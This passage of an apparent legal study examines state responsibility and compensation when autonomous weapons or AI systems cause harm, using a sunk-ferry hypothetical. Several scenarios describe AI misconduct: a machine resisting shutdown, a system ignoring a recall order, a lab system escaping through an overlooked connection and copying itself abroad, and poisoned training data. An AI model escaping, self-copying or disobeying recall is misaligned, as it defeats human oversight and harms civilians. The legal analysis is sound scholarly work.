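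Comparing error rates also leaves out how errors spread. Because every copy of a system shares its learned objective, several ferries could sink before anyone knew enough to be guilty. Heller could reply that a safer system might still kill fewer civilians overall, even with these repeated failures. But the size of the responsibility gap would then depend on how quickly states investigate and share their findings, as well as on how often their weapons fail.

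### Making states pay without proof of fault

Law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of IHL without any human acting intentionally or recklessly. She thinks nobody can or should be criminally liable in such cases, and she does not want to stretch criminal law to cover the resulting deaths. One of her examples is the sinking of a cruise ship.

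Crootof proposes making the state pay instead of punishing a person. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages, and a war tort would be a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. Victims would not have to prove that anyone in the state's armed forces was at fault. She compares the change to the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured people in new ways and courts developed modern tort law in response. Tort law could make those who ran a useful but dangerous activity pay for the harm it caused, without treating everyone involved as a criminal.

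Under this proposal, State A would have to pay for sinking the ferry only if the sinking was a serious violation. If a reasonable mistake means that State A broke no rule, it would owe nothing. Crootof went further in a second article, in 2022, proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. The families would then need to show only that State A's attack had killed their relatives.

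Yael Ronen's 2009 article "Avoid or Compensate?" had already argued for compensation after lawful attacks. It concerned incidental harm, such as the death of a family living next to an arms depot that an army bombs. IHL permits such an attack if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and gives the survivors no right to payment. Ronen's reasoning applies to any weapon. The ferry is not an obvious example of incidental harm, however, because it was the system's target.

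Diego Mauri's proposal, "Killer Pays", is narrower because it concerns only states that use autonomous weapons. Its name echoes the "polluter pays" principle in environmental law. A state that gains a military advantage from an unpredictable weapon would also pay when the weapon harms people who gained nothing from it. This suits the ferry well, but it makes liability depend on whether the weapon counts as autonomous. A state could avoid paying by having an operator press a button to confirm each target, even if he had only a few seconds to look. Ronen's approach and Crootof's later one do not create that incentive, since they do not depend on how the weapon works.

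### The satellite that fell on Canada

States have accepted strict liability for one dangerous technology, space flight. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object is "absolutely liable" for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If one satellite damages another in space, the launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The stricter rule protects people who take no part in space flight and cannot avoid the debris.

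On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive material from its nuclear reactor. Canada spent about C$14 million on finding and removing the debris, and claimed a little over C$6 million from the Soviet Union. It did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had built or operated the satellite carelessly. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full settlement, without admitting liability.

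Because liability was strict, Canada did not have to argue about secret Soviet technology, and State B would not have to argue about how the harbour defence was trained. The two governments still disagreed about whether the convention covered the cost of cleaning up, and Canada accepted about half of what it had asked for. If negotiations fail, the convention lets either side set up a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it should be.

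The satellite rule is an imperfect precedent for weapons. Debris rarely hits anyone, so governments could accept the rule while expecting to pay little. Armies use weapons to destroy things, and wars produce thousands of claims between enemies who may refuse to negotiate. Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would agree to no-fault payments for autonomous weapons. Governments would more easily accept a rule limited to civilians from neutral states, such as the passengers on State B's ferry, who are in much the same position as people under the path of a satellite. But that rule would leave out the civilians most likely to die, who live in the countries at war.

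### Whether paying lets individuals off

Human Rights Watch also objected in principle that no-fault compensation "is not the same as accountability". Such schemes can suit products like vaccines, which benefit society but injure a few people. The group did not think autonomous weapons warranted the same treatment. Payment would help victims, but it would not condemn anyone, and a state could come to regard civilian deaths as a routine expense.

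Strict liability for the state does not stop a prosecutor from charging an officer, and neither does state responsibility in general. If the officer in the second sinking knew that his system attacked every radar emitter, State A's payment to the families gives him no defence. The practical danger is that a government pays quickly to avoid an inquiry that might lead to a trial. A compensation scheme could reduce this danger by requiring the state to publish the cause of each incident as well as pay compensation.

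Strict liability would also remove part of the incentive to stay ignorant that Kwik describes. Ignorance may keep an officer out of prison, but his government would still have to pay. State A would pay for the second ferry whether or not anyone had investigated the first, so it would save money by finding and fixing the cause.

The strength of this incentive depends on the amount paid. If State A paid what the United States gave the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, about $249,000 per death, the 12 deaths would cost it about $3 million. At the $6,000 the US military paid for each death at the hospital in Kunduz, they would cost $72,000. A navy might retrain a weapon to avoid paying $3 million, but $72,000 would give it little reason to.

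### Where a claim could go

A right to compensation is of little use if nobody can enforce it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and only if both have consented. States can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, joining a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or making a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction, which most have not done. Iran's case over Flight 655 and the case that Canada and others brought against Iran over Flight 752 both relied on civil aviation treaties, which would not apply to a ferry. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has its own compulsory settlement system, but it lets states exclude disputes about military activities.

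The families might sue State A in their own country's courts, but they would face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally may not judge another state. Italian courts allowed victims of German forces in the Second World War to claim damages from Germany, but in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. The court accepted that the acts were serious crimes, but held that Germany kept its immunity even though the victims had no other effective way to get compensation.

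Some national courts have resisted the ruling. Italy's constitutional court refused in 2014 to give it full effect, and Ukraine's supreme court decided in 2022 that Russia could not rely on immunity for harm from its invasion. But both decisions concerned attacks on the court's own country. The ferry sank near State A's harbour, so a court in State B would have to go further than those courts did.

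In State A's own courts, foreign-state immunity does not apply, but domestic law may protect the government. Human Rights Watch used the United States as its main example because American law generally favours people who sue. Congress has allowed many claims against the federal government, but not claims over policy choices, wartime combat activities or harm that arises in a foreign country. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and lost because of the combat exception.

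It also protected the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. American contractors have a further defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide a danger it knew about. A learned objective could weaken this defence. If the navy ordered a system that attacks only missiles, one that attacks every radar emitter does not meet the specification. The families could also argue that the design was defective because a safer alternative, a simulator with ferries in it, was available. Human Rights Watch thought such claims would usually fail because the technology is complex and there are few similar products to compare. In the ferry case the alternative is easy to explain to a judge, but the manufacturer could still rely on its immunity for combat.

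Governments sometimes create a special body when ordinary courts are not enough. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, drew its money from Iraq's oil revenue and had paid out about $52 billion by 2022. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had no such source. In 2009 it awarded each country more than $160 million, but neither is known to have paid the other.

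The Council of Europe created a Register of Damage for Ukraine in 2023, and it began accepting claims the next year. The register records claims and evidence but cannot decide what Russia owes. In December 2025 more than 30 countries signed a convention to establish a claims commission that would decide the amounts. Neither body has its own money for compensation, and supporters have looked to Russian assets frozen abroad. The register covers only harm in Ukraine from Russia's wrongful acts since 24 February 2022, so it would not cover people killed in another war. But it shows that governments can collect evidence before anyone has agreed who will pay.

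### What State B and the families could claim

If the sinking was an internationally wrongful act of State A, State B could demand reparation and guarantees of non-repetition. It could negotiate, propose arbitration, or go to the International Court of Justice if it can show consent to the court's jurisdiction. Under current law, it could not demand payment simply because the weapon was dangerous. Strict liability for autonomous weapons remains a proposal, and the space convention does not cover a missile fired from a harbour.

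The families have fewer options. They could sue the government or the manufacturer in State A, subject to that state's immunity rules. If State A belongs to a regional human rights system and the ferry was in its waters, they could try the national courts and then complain to a court such as the European Court of Human Rights. They could also ask prosecutors in State A to investigate, or send information to the ICC, but they could not compel either to bring charges.

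Otherwise the families depend on their own government. International law allows State B to take up its nationals' claims but does not require it to, and State B may give them up in exchange for a trade agreement or better relations. If State A pays, the money goes to State B, and whether it reaches the families depends largely on State B's law.

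## 2016 to 2026: is the system's conduct an act of the state?

State B has a claim only if the sinking was an act of State A. If sailors had torpedoed the ferry, it clearly would have been, because the navy is a state organ. But no sailor chose the ferry as a target. The International Law Commission assumed that every act of a state involves "some action or omission" by people, and lawyers disagree about how closely that human action must be connected to what a machine does.

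### Machines beyond human control

Some early doubts concerned machines far more capable than a harbour defence. In 2016, Castel and Castel, in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, imagined computers that rewrite their own software until they are more intelligent than people. Such machines would be free of their original instructions and could resist attempts to turn them off. Pacholska cites Castel and Castel for the view that a state is not responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless the state has direct and effective control over the machine's conduct.

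Requiring effective control would make it harder to attribute a machine's conduct to a state than a soldier's. Courts ask about effective control when a state works through outsiders, such as the contras in Nicaragua, but not when its own forces act. Mexico was held responsible for the soldiers who joined the mob at Angangueo even though they had disobeyed orders. Requiring control would also reward dangerous designs, because a state could avoid responsibility by fielding weapons it cannot stop.

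The international lawyer Jaemin Lee, quoted in Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), writes that whether a state is responsible will depend on how lawyers finally settle what AI is. As Gupta explains the argument, AI systems may one day escape human control so completely that they need their own legal personality. It would then be hard to justify holding owners responsible for acts they neither knew about nor controlled. Lee also suggests that a state could avoid the problem by delegating authority to an AI system, so that the system counts as one of the state's organs or entities.

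Lee's doubt resembles Matthias's argument that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not predict or control. That argument is much weaker when applied to states, because they are already responsible for the acts of officials who act secretly and against orders. But those officials are human, so lawyers still have to explain how a machine's behaviour becomes the conduct of a state.

### Boutin's search for a human contribution

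Boutin infers two conditions from the International Law Commission's work. A human being must have acted or failed to act, and this must have caused or contributed to the breach. She then looks for the relevant human conduct in four kinds of AI system.

| Kind of system | Example | Human conduct that connects it to the state |
|---|---|---|
| An operator has genuine control | Software that helps a soldier recognise objects he can also see for himself | What the operator does |
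| The system acts alone once activated | Air defence in automatic mode | The decision to deploy it and the limits set for its attacks |
| An operator supervises it | Software that suggests targets for an operator to approve | The operator's decision or, if his control is superficial, the decision to adopt and deploy the system |
| The system is an independent agent beyond human control | None exists yet | Possibly none |

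The operator becomes less important as the system does more. An operator who must approve targets faster than he can check them has little influence over the result, even if he formally makes the decision. Boutin therefore turns to the officers and officials who chose the system. They had time to ask about its abilities and risks, and they decided where people could use it and under how much supervision. Adopting a system without checking that it is reliable can contribute directly to an unlawful attack.

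Their decisions set the limits within which an air defence system fires in automatic mode, and this connects the system to the state. An independent agent might change until those limits no longer shaped its behaviour. Boutin thinks the connection to any human conduct could then be "too vague and weak to ground attribution of conduct", though she is speculating about future machines that might even be sentient.

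Even then, she argues, the machine's conduct could count as the state's. Lawyers could treat the machine as an agent acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, which would bring its conduct under Article 8 of the ILC Articles. She adds that Article 7, the rule on officials who exceed their authority, might cover a machine that went beyond its instructions.

Boutin has reservations about this solution because it treats software as an independent agent with some subjectivity. That could support claims that AI systems are moral agents or legal persons, which she considers highly debatable. She would prefer to preserve the role of humans both in controlling the technology and in the law of responsibility. Overall, she concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. Gupta describes her as absolving the state when the system is fully autonomous, but that description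 overlooks her suggestion about Article 8.

Her suggestion has a technical flaw. Gaeta points out that Article 7 does not apply to people whose conduct is attributed to the state only under Article 8. Lawyers could avoid the problem by comparing the machine to a soldier instead of a hired civilian, since Article 7 covers state organs. That comparison is also more natural for a weapon that belongs to the navy.

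### Whether anyone has to have caused the breach

Gaeta's main objection is that Boutin should not look for a human cause. As Roberto Ago argued when he developed the rules, a legal rule connects an official's conduct to the state, whatever the natural cause of events. Gaeta concludes that it is enough for people carrying out a state function to have deployed the system, even if the system's autonomous action then caused the breach.

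She also argues that Boutin's position is inconsistent. Boutin accepts that the decision to deploy is a sufficient cause when the system is an air defence system in automatic mode, or software whose advice an operator cannot really check. If causation is that broad, Gaeta sees no reason why the same decision should not be enough for a more independent machine. But if every deployed system passes the causation test, the test is unnecessary.

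Gaeta also argues that if a human had to cause the breach before the state could answer for it, some events could be contrary to international law without being anyone's wrongful act, a category the ILC Articles do not contain. The rules on attacks also bind the warring parties directly. Gaeta contrasts them with the duty to rescue people at sea, under which states must require the master of a ship to help. Lawyers can debate whether that duty applies to a ship with no master on board, but the ban on attacking civilians still binds a state that uses an uncrewed system.

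Gaeta worries that governments would use the opposite view to disown attacks by saying that unexplained software had carried them out, which would make violations almost impossible to establish. She calls doubts about attribution "a dangerous intellectual exercise".

Samuli Haataja reached a similar result for cyber operations in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. He argues that lawyers should ask whether the official who used the software acted with apparent authority, not whether the software did. One of his examples is based on Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that had infiltrated an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and worked there without real-time instructions. In the example, an official secretly alters the malware so that it also disrupts a competitor of the official's family business. The state might escape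 responsibility because the official had a private purpose, but not because the software was autonomous. Despite the private purpose, the state might still be responsible if the attack came through infrastructure that others associate with it.

Haataja applies the same reasoning to a private company that the law authorises to carry out a cyberattack for a state. If the company's software learns, behaves unpredictably and damages computers in another country, causing that damage is still an act of the state. If the company adds a feature that locks civilians' files until they pay a ransom, it is pursuing its own goals, and the state is not responsible for that part of the attack.

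Gaeta has the better argument about weapons that armed forces launch, but she and Boutin disagree less than it appears. Gaeta describes Boutin's hardest case as a system in which no operator can intervene. But Boutin accepts that the state is responsible for air defence in automatic mode, and she treats a system whose operator has no meaningful chance to intervene the same way. Her doubts concern only machines that evolve beyond human control, so she and Gaeta reach the same result for every weapon that now exists.

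Even with causation removed, Gaeta's test does not always show which events form part of a person's conduct. It identifies whose conduct counts, which is that of anyone performing a function of the state. If sailors switch on a weapon and it attacks a ship, they have carried out an attack. The connection is less obvious if an official fails to prevent something, and Gaeta acknowledges that establishing causation for omissions would be a challenge.

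### The weapon as an agent of the state

Pacholska agrees with Gaeta that state responsibility does not require causation, but she looks for a particular human decision. She distinguishes existing autonomous weapons, which choose individual targets from categories that people have defined, from "fully autonomous" ones, which could change their own rules beyond a predetermined framework. She doubts that anyone will field the second kind. If someone did, she thinks existing law would still cover the case, because IHL places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. If a commander cannot foresee that a weapon will attack only lawful targets, he violates those duties by using it, and his conduct is attributable to the state.

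Making the state's responsibility depend on the commander having acted wrongfully could be unfair to him. Pacholska imagines a commander using a very complex weapon that has passed its legal review, in conditions like those in which it was tested. The weapon malfunctions anyway. Under such a rule, he could face disciplinary or even criminal charges for a failure he had no reason to expect.

Pacholska therefore proposes that future law treat fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state. The ILC Articles do not mention agents, but their commentary often uses the phrase "organs or agents". In a 1949 opinion, the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts", whether paid or unpaid. Pacholska thinks nothing in this definition prevents its use for objects. Lawyers could then read Article 4 as covering both organs and agents, and the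 state would answer directly for what the weapon did. She limits the idea to state responsibility and does not want to give weapons rights or treat them as morally responsible.

Gupta replies that the absence of a prohibition is not a legal basis. The 1949 definition is also weak support, because it refers to persons and the court was deciding whether the United Nations could claim compensation for harm to people working for it. But Pacholska proposes her idea as future law and says it needs more research.

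It may also be possible to spare a blameless commander without changing the law. Attribution does not make him guilty of a crime. The difficulty arises because Pacholska treats his decision to use the weapon as the wrongful act. If lawyers instead ask whether the attack itself broke the rules, as Gaeta does, a court can find against the state without finding that the commander did anything wrong. This would give Pacholska much of what she wants, if the relevant rule can be broken without fault.

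### AI agents built to follow treaties

The same question arises for software that a government might use in trade, intelligence or military planning. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. States could then promise each other that their software would comply with it, but the promise would be worth less if a state could deny responsibility for an agent that broke the treaty.

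*Treaty-Following AI* compares several legal solutions. States could negotiate a special liability treaty, but that might take too long. They could give AI agents international legal personality, but this would separate the agents from the states whose promises they are supposed to keep. A state could also give an agent legal personality under domestic law and make it an official organ. The paper favours treating the agent's conduct as the state's without giving the agent any legal personality.

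The argument begins with the International Law Commission's words. An act of the state must involve "some" human action, which does not mean that humans must perform all of it. Someone has to configure the agent, give it instructions and put it to use, and that may be enough. The proposal then offers three possible grounds for attribution:

- **Complete dependence:** International courts can treat a group as a state organ, whatever its official status, if it is only an instrument of the state and depends on it completely. An AI agent cannot run without computing power, which the state supplies.
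- **Effective control:** A state gives the agent its instructions and should be able to halt it at any moment. States rarely have such direct power over people, whom they usually control by threatening consequences.
- **Adoption:** Under Article 11, a state can accept conduct as its own. It is unclear whether a state could do this in advance, before it knows what the agent will do.

An AI agent's dependence on a state's computing power is a promising but untested ground for attributing its conduct to that state. The International Court of Justice found that even the contras were not dependent enough on the United States to be treated as an American organ. An agent is more dependent than a rebel group in one respect, because it stops as soon as its computers do, but it depends on the state in this way only while the state controls those computers. The effective control argument has a similar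 weakness, because it relies on an off switch that might not work.

These theories are unnecessary for a weapon that sailors switch on, because the sailors already connect it to the state. They would be more useful for an agent that works for months with little human involvement.

### A treaty clause that could make matters worse

States could settle attribution by treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests a clause making each party responsible for any AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control. The clause would also prevent a software agent from reasoning that the treaty does not bind it because it is neither a party nor a party's representative.

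In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) agree with Gaeta that the conduct of a military cyber command is the state's under Article 4, whether a person or a machine carries out the operation. They propose a clause that would make a state responsible for autonomous action "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". The state would not be responsible if it proved both that the system had a high enough score for human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's "programmed operational parameters".

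The score runs from 0 to 1. People's ability to override the system counts for 30% of it, their understanding of the system and their ability to predict it count for 25% each, and the time they have to intervene and the records they can audit count for 10% each. The required score depends on π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target in the system's target set is civilian. With the illustrative values that Nayak and colleagues choose, the required score is 0.7π + 0.28. If that target is certainly civilian, the required score is 0.98, and no system in their study reaches it.

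Nayak and colleagues wrote the clause for cyber weapons. The problem with applying it to the ferry is that the state would have its best chance of escaping responsibility when the system had learned something different from what its authorisation described. State A could say that the harbour defence was authorised to attack only missiles. On that list of targets π is close to zero, so the required score falls to about 0.28. State A could add that sinking a ferry was outside the system's parameters. State B would answer that the real targets included every ship with a radar, which would raise the required score to 0.98.

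Existing law is stricter. If a naval officer had orders to attack only missiles and sank a ferry instead, State A would be responsible for the sinking under Article 7. A treaty on AI should not excuse a state when an AI system violates its instructions in the same way.

### The ferry and the ignored recall order

Boutin, Pacholska, Gaeta and Haataja would all attribute the sinking of the ferry to State A. The officers who deployed the harbour defence and set its limits provide the human contribution that Boutin requires. Pacholska would point to the commander's decision to use it, and Gaeta to the attack that members of the navy launched. A legal analysis in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) starts from the same principle, that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts even when they involve AI.

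The learned objective does not change this result. None of the officers knew that the system would attack every radar emitter, but attribution does not require that knowledge. Boutin's causal test should not require it either. If the test counted people as contributing to a breach only when they could foresee it, it would add a general requirement of fault, which the International Law Commission deliberately left out.

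In the harsher version of the case, the system receives a recall order and continues its attack. State B does not need Article 7 to attribute this attack, because the navy began it by activating the system, and it remains the navy's attack even if the navy tries and fails to call it off. The same would be true of a torpedo that failed to respond to a signal to turn back. Article 7 might seem to apply if the system is compared to a disobedient sailor, but Gupta objects that the article refers to the approving commander and not to the machine.

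Treating the system as an agent makes the case harder. If the system is like a state organ, as Pacholska proposes, Article 7 would cover its disobedience and State A would be responsible. If it is like a private helper under Article 8, State B might have to prove effective control. According to the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the international law of cyber operations, such control includes the ability to order an operation to stop. State A gave that order, but it had no effect. Castel and Castel's test would raise the same difficulty. State B's claim is therefore more secure if lawyers treat the harbour defence simply as a weapon.

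### The system that leaves the laboratory

Suppose a navy laboratory in State A is training a system to find weaknesses in computer networks, and nobody has approved the system for use. During a training run, it leaves the laboratory through a connection that the engineers overlooked and shuts down the traffic-control computers of a port in State B.

The engineers work for a state organ, so what they did is State A's conduct. The intrusion is much less clearly State A's conduct, because no one decided to use the system against anybody. Pacholska's argument from present law relies on a commander's decision, and here there was none. Her proposal to treat the system as an agent might fill the gap, but she developed it for weapons that a state has fielded. The 1949 definition of an agent also covers only those whom an organ has "charged" with one of its functions, and the engineers had given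 the system a training exercise, not a task in State B.

Gaeta's reasoning only partly fits the case. The engineers were performing a state function when they ran the system, but she writes about systems that people have deployed, whereas the engineers' most obvious failure was an omission, leaving a connection open. Boutin's approach is easier to apply because she counts the conduct of developers as well as commanders. The engineers trained the system to break into networks and failed to isolate it, and both contributed to the intrusion. The causal test, which seems unnecessary for a launched weapon, helps here to identify which human conduct matters.

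Investigators might be able to prove where the system came from without resolving the legal question. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes technical evidence of whose system acted from evidence of who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and it treats deployment as the act that triggers state responsibility. In the laboratory case, traces in the code could lead back to State A, but there would be no record of a deployment.

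Under the tests in *Treaty-Following AI*, the system's conduct might cease to be State A's halfway through the intrusion. At first the system depends on the laboratory's computers, and the engineers can stop it by cutting the power. If it copies itself to servers in another country, it no longer depends on State A, and the engineers may have no way to stop it. This would be an odd result, because a state should not escape responsibility by losing control of something it built.

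If the intrusion is not State A's act, State B can still argue that State A failed to prevent it. Gupta relies on this kind of duty for systems that escape human control, and the Corfu Channel case shows that a state can be responsible for what it fails to do. But this case would be harder to prove, because State A could answer that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Some definitions of cross-border harm also refer to physical consequences, which a computer failure may not have. However, *Treaty-Following AI* cites Talita Dias's finding that most states that have taken a position apply the duty to online harm as well.

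### The borrowed harbour defence

Suppose State A lends its harbour defence to State D, which is fighting a separate war. State D's sailors switch it on, and it sinks a ferry. The sinking is State D's act for the same reasons that the original sinking was State A's. It makes no difference that State D's navy did not build the system or know what it had learned.

State A's position depends on what it knew and how much it still controlled. Lending the weapon is not enough to make State A responsible for the attack. Haataja similarly notes that supplying malware does not by itself give a state effective control over the group that uses it. But State A may be responsible for its own help, because Article 16 of the ILC Articles prohibits a state from knowingly assisting another state's wrongful act. Boutin explains that a state supplying targeting support could acquire this knowledge if it learned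 of repeated mistakes. She adds that the duty to ensure respect for IHL may also cover what a state should have known.

If State A lent the system before any ferry had sunk, it would probably lack the knowledge that Article 16 requires. If it had already investigated the first sinking and learned that the system attacks every radar emitter, it could hardly claim ignorance. Keeping the finding from State D would make its position worse.

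Pacholska's proposal to treat the weapon as an agent could complicate matters when State A lends a weapon to State B. Under Article 6, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct is attributed to the borrowing state. The International Law Commission explains that the organ must act under the borrower's exclusive direction and control. This requirement normally doesn't matter for a borrowed weapon, but if the weapon is treated as an agent, State B's lawyers would want to know whether State A could still update the software or switch it off remotely.

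The dependence test raises a similar problem. If the system runs on State A's servers, it depends on State A even while it follows State D's orders. State B might then have a claim against both A and D, and each could argue that the other was in charge.

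## 2022 to 2026: did the state break a rule?

Even if the sinking of the ferry is State A's act, State B still has to show that the act broke a rule. Besides IHL, the attack falls under the law on the use of force, which determines when one state may use force against another. Its central rule is the prohibition in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. State A's war with State C gave it no right to use force against State B, which was neutral. Other duties apply earlier, while a state is building or buying a weapon.

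Many of these rules require a result without specifying how much effort a state must make to achieve it. State B's claim may depend on this required level of effort, called the standard of care.

### Three standards of care

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has examined what a state owes when it lets an AI system use force in self-defence and the system attacks by mistake. She found little written about the standard of care for self-defence and nothing about how it applies to AI, so she calls her conclusions tentative.

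Under strict liability, a state violates the Charter whenever it responds with force to an attack that did not exist, however careful it was. Article 51 gives this some support, because it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Under objective reasonableness, the state is not responsible if it honestly believed it was under attack and a reasonable state with the same information would have believed the same. The United States suggested something similar after it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. Deeks thinks states are most likely to accept this standard. She reaches the same conclusion for IHL, except where a particular rule sets its own standard.

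With an AI system, most of the relevant care comes long before the attack. According to Deeks, a reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it in development and in realistic conditions, and review whether using it would be lawful. She says the state should also require very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers try to break into it, and test it against an opposing AI system. If states think these more demanding checks go beyond what is reasonable, she proposes that they adopt a higher standard, "abundance of caution", which would include them.

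Moving the test to earlier decisions weakens one reason for excusing mistakes, which is that nobody had time to deliberate. Milanovic tentatively accepts excusing mistakes in self-defence when people react on the spot. That may cover a ship's crew facing an approaching aircraft, but it doesn't cover engineers who spend years building a harbour defence.

### Flawed, poisoned and competing vehicles

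Deeks applies the standards to armed underwater vehicles that patrol by themselves and fire missiles when they detect an attack on the state that owns them.

In Deeks's first scenario, two foreign warships pass peacefully through the owner's territorial sea, but a flaw in the system causes the vehicles to misread this as an imminent attack and sink them. The owner had put the vehicles through its military's standard tests. Under strict liability, the owner violated the ban on force. Under objective reasonableness, it may have broken no rule, but Deeks would require it to prove that its precautions were reasonable. Even if it broke no rule, it might have to pay for the damage, though lawyers dispute this. It would probably fail the abundance of caution standard, because rigorous testing should have exposed the fault.

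The result under IHL is different because warships are military objectives, so attacking them in wartime would not violate the principle of distinction. The owner would be responsible only if it had no reasonable basis for believing that its vehicles would attack nothing but military targets.

In the poisoned version, a hostile state tampers with the vehicles' training data. The vehicles then mistake a third country's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire at it and at a naval centre on land. If the tampering came before the owner's weapons review, the owner probably violated the ban on force, provided that a reasonable state would have protected its data and run tests that revealed the problem. If the hostile state instead hacked the vehicles after testing, an owner with reasonable security has a better defence. Under abundance of caution, that defence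 would require very strong security and an intruder whose skill no reasonable state would have foreseen.

Under IHL, Deeks again asks whether the owner reasonably believed that the vehicles would spare civilians and were safe from tampering. The hostile state arguably violated IHL too, by enabling an indiscriminate attack. If it could foresee that the vehicles would launch missiles, the argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against the third country is also stronger.

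The competing vehicles belong to two states that tested their systems separately and did not expect them to meet. One state's vehicles approach the other's and scan them with sonar. The second group jams the sonar, as it was trained to do. The first group treats the jamming as hostile and fires warning shots, and the second group sinks the first. Deeks finds no violation of IHL, because the missiles hit only military targets. She thinks both states probably acted unreasonably under the law on the use of force, because so many states now use such vehicles that these two should have foreseen the escalation. She writes that the same encounter might have been an excusable surprise in 2015.

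The last scenario is closest to the ferry case in that every vehicle behaves as its training prepared it to. In every scenario, Deeks considers what the owner reasonably believed about its own weapon. Under this approach, unlike in the older cases on mistaken targets, State A could argue that it reasonably expected its system to attack only missiles. The argument is plausible, but very little state practice supports it.

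### Whether a state must intend to use force

Most specialists on the use of force think that Article 2(4) prohibits only intentional force, though they differ on what a state must intend. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, distinguishes three versions:

- **Specific intent:** the state meant to hit a particular target in another state, and hit it.
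- **Hostile intent:** the state meant to use force against the state that it hit, even if it struck the wrong target there.
- **General intent:** the state meant to use force against someone.

State A would not be responsible if the rule required specific or hostile intent, because it never meant to use force against State B. It would be responsible if general intent were enough, because it switched the system on to use force in its war with State C.

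Buchan rejects all three and argues that a state can violate Article 2(4) without intention or negligence. Supporters of a hostile intent requirement rely partly on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Buchan answers that the Charter prohibits force, which is broader than war. Supporters also point out that a state cannot threaten force unintentionally, and that Article 2(4) covers threats and uses of force together. He replies that threatening force and using it are different acts, so they can have different requirements.

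Both sides rely on the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China protested without expressly invoking Article 2(4). Those who think the article requires hostile intent say this was because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia. Buchan, on the other side, notes that China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. His reading is reasonable, but diplomats condemning an attack rarely specify which legal test they are applying.

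Recent statements about cyber operations support him more clearly. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", so they don't require intention. The African Union refers to expected effects. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, also sees international law moving gradually towards objective standards, and argues that AI strengthens the trend because investigators may find no human intention behind what a system did. But the statements concern only cyber operations, and governments' reactions to Flight 655 support the opposite view. Whether an honest mistake can excuse a missile attack remains unsettled.

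### Causation and foreseeability

If fault is not required, a state might have to answer for every remote effect of its conduct. Buchan prevents this by requiring that the state caused the harm. He treats causation as part of the rule against force rather than part of attribution.

He begins with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct. The ferry would not have sunk if State A had left its system off, so the test is easy to meet. But the test works badly when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. If several states separately attack the same military network, each can say the network would have gone down anyway.

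The state's conduct must also be close enough to the harm for responsibility to be fair. Norway looks at how directly a cyber operation led to its effects, and the United States asks whether it "proximately" resulted in them. Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the effects in the ordinary course of events. If a state flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm and it crashes in another country, the state is responsible for the damage. If the forecast was good and freak weather brought the drone down, the state is not responsible.

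This test is stricter than negligence, because a state can take every reasonable precaution and still foresee harm. In one of Buchan's examples, a state secretly places malware on a nuclear facility's isolated network, and a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet. The state is responsible for damage elsewhere even if it took reasonable steps to contain the malware, because it could foresee that the malware might escape.

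Testing still matters a great deal under Buchan's approach. He argues that if a state deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing, almost everything the system does is foreseeable. But if a system has been comprehensively tested and has resisted attempts to deceive it, he would treat a later successful deception as unforeseeable. In most cases, then, a state benefits from the same precautions under his approach as under Deeks's.

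They could differ if testing reveals a danger that engineers cannot remove. Suppose State A finds that its system would attack one in 500 passing civilian ships, and no feasible change reduces the rate. If 1,000 ships pass in a year, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. State A could argue that it had done everything a reasonable state could to improve the system, although a critic would say that no reasonable state would then switch it on. The argument is irrelevant under Buchan's test, because State A knew an attack was likely.

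Buchan considered a case in which a state programs software to copy data from foreign computers, but the software deletes the data or shuts down the network to meet objectives it has perceived for itself. He thought current technology had not reached this stage. But he argued that a state should be responsible if it deploys a system without being reasonably confident of how it will behave, because the state should foresee that the system might use force.

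### Force majeure

Even if State A violated an obligation, it might have an excuse. Article 23 of the ILC Articles covers force majeure, which is an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. The ILC gives the example of a military aircraft that bad weather forces into another country's airspace. The excuse does not apply if complying has merely become harder or more expensive.

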